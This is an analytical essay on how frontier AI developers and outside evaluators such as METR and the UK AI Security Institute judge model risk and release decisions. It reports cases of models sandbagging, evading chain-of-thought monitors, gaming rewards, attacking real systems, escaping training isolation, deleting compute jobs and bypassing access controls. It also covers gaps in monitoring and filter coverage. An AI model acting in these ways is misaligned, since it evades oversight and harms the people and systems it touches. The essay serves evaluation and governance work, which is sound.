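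The problem is worst for automated research. Anthropic wants to know whether its models could replace its researchers or double the pace of progress, and no set of graded questions can answer that. The card therefore also draws on a survey of employees, examples of the model's mistakes and the trend in its general ability. Mythos Preview improved more than the earlier trend predicted, which could have been a sign that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff attributed the gains to other causes and concluded that the model was below the threshold. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends on Anthropic's own explanation of why its model improved.

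In February, with its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that this argument did not adequately support its conclusion. People who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but 16 people with the same employer and similar tools are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

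Outside evaluators are running out of hard tests too. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR wrote that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

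### Low scores that hide ability

Under-elicitation means a test fails to bring out everything a model can do. Refusals are one simple cause, and they left it unclear whether GPT-6 Astra had passed the cutoff on one of OpenAI's biology tests. Testers can also give a model poor tools, vague instructions or too little time. All of these problems lower the score and make the model look safer. A company that wants to release a model has little commercial reason to keep improving a test whose result favors release.

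A model could also sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model could sandbag undetected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this on its own, so the experiment is not a reason to reject any particular score. But it weakens a common reason for trusting low scores, which is that the company would notice sandbagging.

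OpenAI's framework calls for caution about test results when a model sandbags. It would be sensible to apply some of that caution as soon as a model can sandbag undetected, most obviously to Astra's low scores on the tests for the Critical level in biology.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will treat customers. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

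Researchers can count how often a model writes that it might be in a test, but the count is only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signals of test awareness in the model's internal activity and then suppressed them. If a model behaves worse with those signals suppressed, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. This method is better than counting remarks, but it works only for signals that researchers can identify.

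Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. Unlike a well-behaved model, a dangerous one has a reason to act differently when it spots a test.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes the alignment test. If m is our initial estimate and p is the chance that a misaligned model passes, then after a pass:

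chance of misalignment = (m × p) / (m × p + 1 − m)

If misaligned models rarely recognise the test and pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers our estimate that a model is misaligned from 5% to about 1%. If they usually recognise it and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 4.5%. The company would see the same perfect result in both cases. METR (2026) raised a related concern that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

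A model can also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems. Training a model on many artificial exercises might make this mistake more common. Its suspicion that it is being tested would then be dangerous in real use as well as a nuisance for evaluators.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability, which is how well they can detect misbehaviour this way, is lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

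OpenAI also has some reassuring evidence. These findings come largely from experiments in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. A model that has to write out its reasoning to do something difficult cannot easily conceal a complicated plan, so OpenAI thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

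But lower monitorability makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and OpenAI's monitors caught 80 of them. Astra would be flagged half as often if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 80 times and the monitors caught only 50%.

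Astra is probably better behaved, since it also did far better in the honeypot test, which recorded what the models did. The size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and wants ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to produce such reasoning regardless of how it will act. thezvi reports that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot" and disclosed this in the August report. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but the pressure could weaken its case for low risk, which depends partly on models being bad at keeping things out of their reasoning.

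### Eleven months without biology filters

A developer can measure a danger correctly and choose a good safeguard but fail to switch it on. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside vendors' workers rate answers and test models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

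The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, so staff had no log of suspicious requests to alert them. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding people whose job was to attack the model, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. It also argued that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction.

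The search is fairly reassuring, since the 62 exchanges it found are fewer than one in two million. But it could not cover transcripts that Anthropic had deleted, and Sonnet 5 may have missed some cases. The argument about repeated interaction is weaker than it sounds. The workers, whom only the vendors had vetted, averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so some of them had plenty of opportunity for a long project, even if most were doing their assigned work.

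The blog post reports that because of the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic had therefore overestimated its protections when it published its February ratings. Its estimate of the risk was probably close, but it had no way of knowing this until it checked the transcripts.

Better tests of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap. The protection that a filter provides depends on two numbers:

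share of dangerous requests blocked = share that reach the filter × share of those that it catches

Testers who try to get past a filter measure how well it blocks the requests it screens. The gap was in coverage, because the filter screened none of this traffic. A company can easily check coverage by regularly sending a harmless test request through every channel and confirming that the filter blocks it.

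Limits on access can fail too. Restricted access was the main safeguard for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including this one. Mythos Preview remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get the model itself or any customer data.

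The August report also describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agent, so staff found out from the missing jobs. They believe the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but have no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

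### What METR thought of the misalignment rating

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment breaks the risk into parts. For each type of misalignment, it considers three quantities:

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic argues that each type of misalignment is unlikely, would do little harm, or would probably run into a safeguard. For example, it thinks a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations without anyone having noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the damage.

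thezvi disagrees with the last step, since if misalignment has escaped every test, the same weakness probably affects the safeguards. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 1% and expects safeguards to miss 10% of the harm. The risk is then 0.1% of the possible harm. But if models are better at concealment than Anthropic believes, both numbers rise together. At 5% and 60%, the risk is 3%, or 30 times as high. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It says that many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to have strong covert abilities.

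*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

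A risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities will become outdated as models improve. If the low risk were mainly due to Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic could keep them and expect them to protect against a slightly better model too. The models METR reviewed were already three months old when it published its review.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described its review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes and did not alter its conclusions. That is a good sign for this review, but a company's veto power still makes outside reviews less informative as a group, because readers may never hear about a suppressed review.

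A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Even a well-built monitor can miss things if it reads too little. According to the blog post's calculations, Anthropic's monitor read only a fraction of 1% of the type of traffic where the attacks behind the company's higher misalignment rating took place.

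Working with outsiders can also improve a developer's own checks. Anthropic's first search for attacks on real organisations missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. One of these transcripts contained the January attack by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

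### METR's second look at automated research

METR had much better access when it assessed the risks from automated research again in the autumn. Anthropic gave it a private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

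These findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk becomes high. They still matter for an "if-then" policy, even when the risk is low, because a company that fails to notice it has crossed a threshold never triggers the duties attached to it.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning very far. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

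The November reviewers saw a great deal but had to withhold the best parts, whereas the October reviewers could publish all of the little they saw. A company that shares its secrets with an evaluator will reasonably want to protect them, so some redaction is a fair condition of access. But in November the public still had to trust a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence, as it does with a developer's own reports, although METR, unlike a developer, doesn't sell the models.

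Outsiders have less time to test a model before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 in September. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluation like this can catch errors in a company's reasoning but is unlikely to catch errors in the company's data.

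### The UK institute's hardest network

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

The institute then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but the institute deliberately left none in this one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that a model that succeeded would have found a route the designers had not intended.

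Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models saturated the test the first time the institute used it, although a faster or cheaper attack could still show some further improvement.

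The run times also show how easily under-elicitation could have hidden the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have had 12 failures under a five-hour limit, and a developer that tested its models for only an afternoon could honestly have reported that they could not do this. A one-day limit would have turned more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures.

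The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are especially useful because the expert tests OpenAI had described covered one browser and one operating system, which did not obviously amount to "many" hardened systems. Zero Energy is much closer to the other way of reaching OpenAI's threshold, a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

All 12 runs broke into the same network, Zero Energy. If each run had the same independent chance of success, this result would put that chance above about 78% with 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to Zero Energy, and other companies' networks could be harder or easier to break into.

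The conditions also favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack. These conditions are reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but the results show very little about the residual risk, which OpenAI's release decision depends on.

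The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, but did not publish the results until 1 December, after the launch. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months. OpenAI may have seen some of the results earlier, but customers and other companies' security teams had to rely on OpenAI's own rating when the models came out.

### Two more outside views of hacking ability

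Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared Astra with Sol on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates on its FrontierCyber test:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra also scored 59%, compared with Sol's 27%, on a test of complete attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. These results support OpenAI's claim of a large jump. They also show that Astra still fails at some things, which Zero Energy could not show, so Irregular's test could still measure improvement in a better model. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, though, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

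In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Epoch AI had only published evidence to work from, so it could not settle the question with new tests.

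The difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters for Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to defenders first. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, because they can often fix a flaw without building a working attack, while attackers need one. If the model's main advance was in exploiting flaws, the case for withholding it was stronger than Anthropic's emphasis on discovery suggested, and the defenders who received it may have gained less.

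### Inside and outside verdicts compared

| Subject | Developer's verdict | Outside verdict | Outsiders' access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's models, July 2026 | Low risk | METR: probably low, but the evidence is far from adequate | Anthropic's internal report only |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low risk | METR: argument does not adequately support this | Some unpublished material |
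| Automated research, July 2026 | Low risk | METR: low, but the early-warning threshold may have been crossed | Extensive unpublished data |
| Hacking by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical capability | AI Security Institute: results support the rating | The models, without cyber safeguards |
| Hacking by Mythos Preview | A striking leap | Epoch AI: real jump in exploiting flaws, unclear gain in finding them | Public evidence |

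The outsiders did not find any of these ratings badly wrong. They agreed most readily when a developer reported a dangerous ability, which is easy to demonstrate, and had more doubts when Anthropic reported a low risk. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic's conclusions about risk have been better than its arguments for them. That is acceptable while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic will need better arguments once models could cause one.

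The table may make developers look better than they are, because outsiders can examine only what a company shares or what is public. It also contains no outside verdict on biological safeguards, where Anthropic had its eleven-month gap. SecureBio found a weak layer in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards, which shows that outsiders can find such faults before release if they have the right version of the model.

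### Do outsiders look beyond the list?

Most of this outside work follows the developer's categories. METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports chapter by chapter, and the UK institute's network test concerned a risk that OpenAI already tracks. Evaluators also depend on developers for early access, so they tend to work on the questions a developer wants answered before a release.

There are exceptions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber risk, loss of control, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. These tests covered risks that are not on the list in Anthropic's main policy, though all of them are on the EU's. METR chose its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating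 without authorisation. A review of a single release could easily miss that risk.

Outside testers sometimes find a problem while testing for a different one. In July, the UK institute was measuring Mythos 5's hacking ability when the model attacked real targets, and Anthropic changed its misalignment rating as a result. But none of the evaluations in the table tested for the everyday harms that make up most entries in the incident databases, such as dangerous advice to someone in distress.

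thezvi's objection to Anthropic's list of eight sabotage pathways suggests a better use for outsiders. A company that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown only that it can handle dangers it thought of. The list would be better evidence if the company had not prepared for those eight in particular, just as an exam is more informative when students haven't seen the questions. Outside evaluators could write such an exam by choosing hazards themselves and not telling the developer in advance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has the authority to request an outside review of the Risk Report, but thezvi noted that it had not requested one for August.

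## What could a release decision rest on besides the list?

A developer can weigh the total risk of its models against their benefits, argue that a particular system is safe, search for hazards nobody has listed, control its models from training onwards, or release them in stages. Governments can demand reports and audits, and OpenAI's leaders now want limits on capability. Most of these approaches already exist in some form, usually at companies that also use a list of risk categories.

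### Weighing total risk against benefits

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions specified the safeguards needed at each level of capability, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an appraisal on GovAI's blog, report two reasons for dropping this approach. Competitors might not pause too, and the implied promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to recognise danger, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold might force the company to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work.

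In Anthropic's Risk Reports, staff now estimate the overall level of risk as well as assessing separate threats, and explain whether the benefits to the world justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about the assessment and any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

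This has advantages over checking categories one by one. Four risks might each look tolerable but be too high in total. Outsiders can also dispute the written reasoning, which can expose measurement failures. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's misalignment rating but found the evidence inadequate. The reports also cover some models that only employees use, which helps with timing failures. But Anthropic promises to weigh benefits only against "the identified risks", so the total still omits any hazard that nobody identified.

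There is little evidence so far that the weighing changes decisions. Anthropic's most cautious release decision of 2026 was to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. It made that decision between two Risk Reports and gave reasons from outside the policy. The estimates are also easy to skew. A company that expects its model to bring forward a cancer treatment by a year could justify almost any risk, and nobody can check that expectation before release.

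Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought dropping the commitment and explaining why was better than either. They also valued the reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals, although the goals are not binding and Anthropic grades its own progress.

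Anthropic has moved a little toward more outside review. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. A review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. In July, however, the company limited access to the fully unredacted report to a group of at least 200people, where previously all staff with regular clearance had access.

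### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case starts from a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the setting in its definition of a safety case. The setting matters for AI because an argument that GPT-6 Astra is safe with restricted access to its hacking abilities would not show that it is safe without those restrictions.

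The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, to argue that a model will not help a novice make a toxin, a developer might claim that the filter sees every request, that it catches nearly all the dangerous ones, and that staff would notice someone who kept trying. Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. Anyone asked to prove that the filters saw every request would have had a good chance of discovering this.

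OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea to training, well before a release decision. They call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on the guidelines, describes the procedure:

- The training team argues that its training methods, the isolation of the model and the monitoring are good enough.
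- Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If staff discover something that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, they activate a plan to pause all the affected runs.

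The veto is stricter than OpenAI's rule for releases. Any one of several people can stop a training run, whereas OpenAI's leadership can approve a release without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. The guidelines also make senior leaders' responsibility for a run part of their performance reviews.

Safety cases could help with all four kinds of failure. Developers can address timing by writing one before training, and a good one has to explain why no unlisted hazard matters. But its evidence comes from the same tests and monitors as before, so it has the same measurement failures. A safety case is also less likely to hold when it depends on more claims. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

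There is very little evidence that safety cases work for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to support research on safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Two years later, OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice and expected them to change. Aviation's record is only partly relevant, because an aircraft's parts behave much the same from one flight to the next, while OpenAI expects new and complex behaviour at each level of AI capability.

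A more basic worry is that the people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue, so they look for evidence that it is safe. The dissent report is a sensible response, though its author may have to work with the training team on the next run.

### Searching for unlisted hazards

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest attempt to deal with risks that a fixed list misses. A developer that signs the Code must assess the four risks it names and also list others that its model could create. The developer then decides which of these other risks are systemic, using what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents. Because this search is part of assessing each model, developers can add risks without anyone revising the Code.

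A search for risks that started from past incidents could have helped with several of the harms in the incident databases. For example, it would have found sexualised deepfakes long before xAI made Grok's image editor easier to use.

The published results are less encouraging. When OpenAI announced its compliance framework, it named only the four areas of risk that the Code prescribes. OpenAI may have considered others in documents it sends only to regulators, so the public can't tell whether its search found any.

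A developer can also satisfy such a duty with very little work, by listing two hundred hazards and writing a paragraph on why each is unlikely. Finding a hazard achieves nothing if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off about the GPT-4o update, the kind of problem an open-ended search is meant to find, and the company released it anyway. A better rule would require a named person to decide before release what to do about each serious concern, and to record the reasons.

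### Controls from training to release

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it controls models before and after release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
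| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Internal deployment is much more dangerous, because a model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests a model's alignment before deploying it internally, and also tests how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour.

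These controls are aimed at timing failures. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases. The break-ins during testing support this, since most involved models that were not yet on sale or ran without their usual protections.

An incident on 20 September provides some evidence of how well the new controls work. An agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more layers of isolation.

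That is a great improvement on the summer, when staff saw agents scanning the network and let the test continue. But the isolation still failed, and most of the delay came after a person started looking. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that does not shorten the time before someone gives the order.

The company also reviews each stage itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them, but nobody outside the company has to agree before a model moves from research to internal deployment. Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve, as it did with Astra.

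### Releasing in steps

A developer can give a model to a few people first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI with Astra's advanced hacking abilities. This approach can reveal measurement and coverage failures, because users do things that testers haven't thought of.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that, during limited use inside OpenAI, a model found many stuck processes on a machine and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI had paused access to the model when problems emerged, and restored limited access after improving its tests and safeguards. The company concluded that tests before deployment remain essential, but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss".

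The size of the first group limits what it can reveal. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 100,000. If 1,000 people use it ten times each, the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

Raising this to 95% would take about 300,000 sessions, and somebody would still have to notice the problem. The early users are also unusual. Vetted security staff may find that a model deletes files or ignores instructions, but they probably won't use it for extortion, so a successful first stage is weaker evidence about misuse than about misalignment.

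Staged release does not protect against harms that are catastrophic the first time they occur, and access restrictions can fail, as they did when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview. Staged release works best for common, reversible harms, which are mostly missing from developers' lists.

It also depends on people reporting what they find. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even when they do no harm. In one published case, a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website. OpenAI's willingness to publish something this embarrassing is some evidence that the policy works, although outsiders can't see the cases it kept private.

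### Reports, audits and outside testers

California, New York and Illinois are turning parts of this into law. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a financial news site. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. No other American state has required such audits before, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

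*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own protections, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The report calls this a first step and says California still needs better evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

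Reporting helps regulators learn from all four kinds of failure, but only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed. Anthropic discovered in August that Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January, and even a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have alerted regulators in the months between.

An audit can catch more, particularly safeguards that a company has described but not implemented. An auditor who checked every route to Anthropic's models might have found the contractor platforms without biology filters. But Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an annual auditor could be judging past conduct by rules the company has already replaced. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will probably miss any hazard the framework omits.

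OpenAI is trying a closer arrangement. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, it said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on site to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The cooling-off rule matters because evaluators, policy researchers and developers hire from the same small group of people. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

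All of these options leave the release decision with the developer, though some companies say they would accept losing it. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, and Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous deployments. Government tests would be less vulnerable to commercial pressure, but they could omit the same risks as the developers' lists. A regulator that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks is as likely as a company running the same tests to miss a chatbot that encourages delusions.

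### Limits on general capability

A release decision could rest on a limit on capability, which would not require predicting particular harms. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed such a limit in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They want AI companies to agree on how far models may exceed human ability and to raise the limit in steps. Each step would require safeguards first, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

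The agreement needs a common measure of capability. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

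perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Models with lower perplexity have usually been more capable in general. Developers can calculate the score with little compute and without asking a model to do anything dangerous.

A limit of this kind could prevent some coverage failures, since it would slow down an unusually capable model even if nobody could say what harm it might do. It would also help with timing if it applied during development. It would do nothing about Grok's image editor or a flattering chatbot, because neither needed a new level of intelligence.

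Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last and most worrying objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model that way. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and will get around safety measures if cheating raises their score.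 A limit on perplexity alone could therefore steer developers towards the kind of training that makes models harder to control.

A broader measure, such as perplexity combined with tests of long tasks, might fix this, though models quickly reach top scores on such tests and companies can train for them. Nobody has adopted a capability limit, so there is no evidence yet that one works. Still, two fierce competitors are discussing a common measure in public and one has published its figures, which is more than most proposals for slowing AI development have achieved.

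### Who decides, and what if competitors don't wait?

Every method that a company runs itself ends with its leaders deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They know that a rival may release a similar model within weeks, a possibility that both OpenAI and Anthropic have written into their policies.

OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI reasons that the rival's model has already raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less of it. Refusing to help criminals achieves little if they can already get the same help elsewhere.

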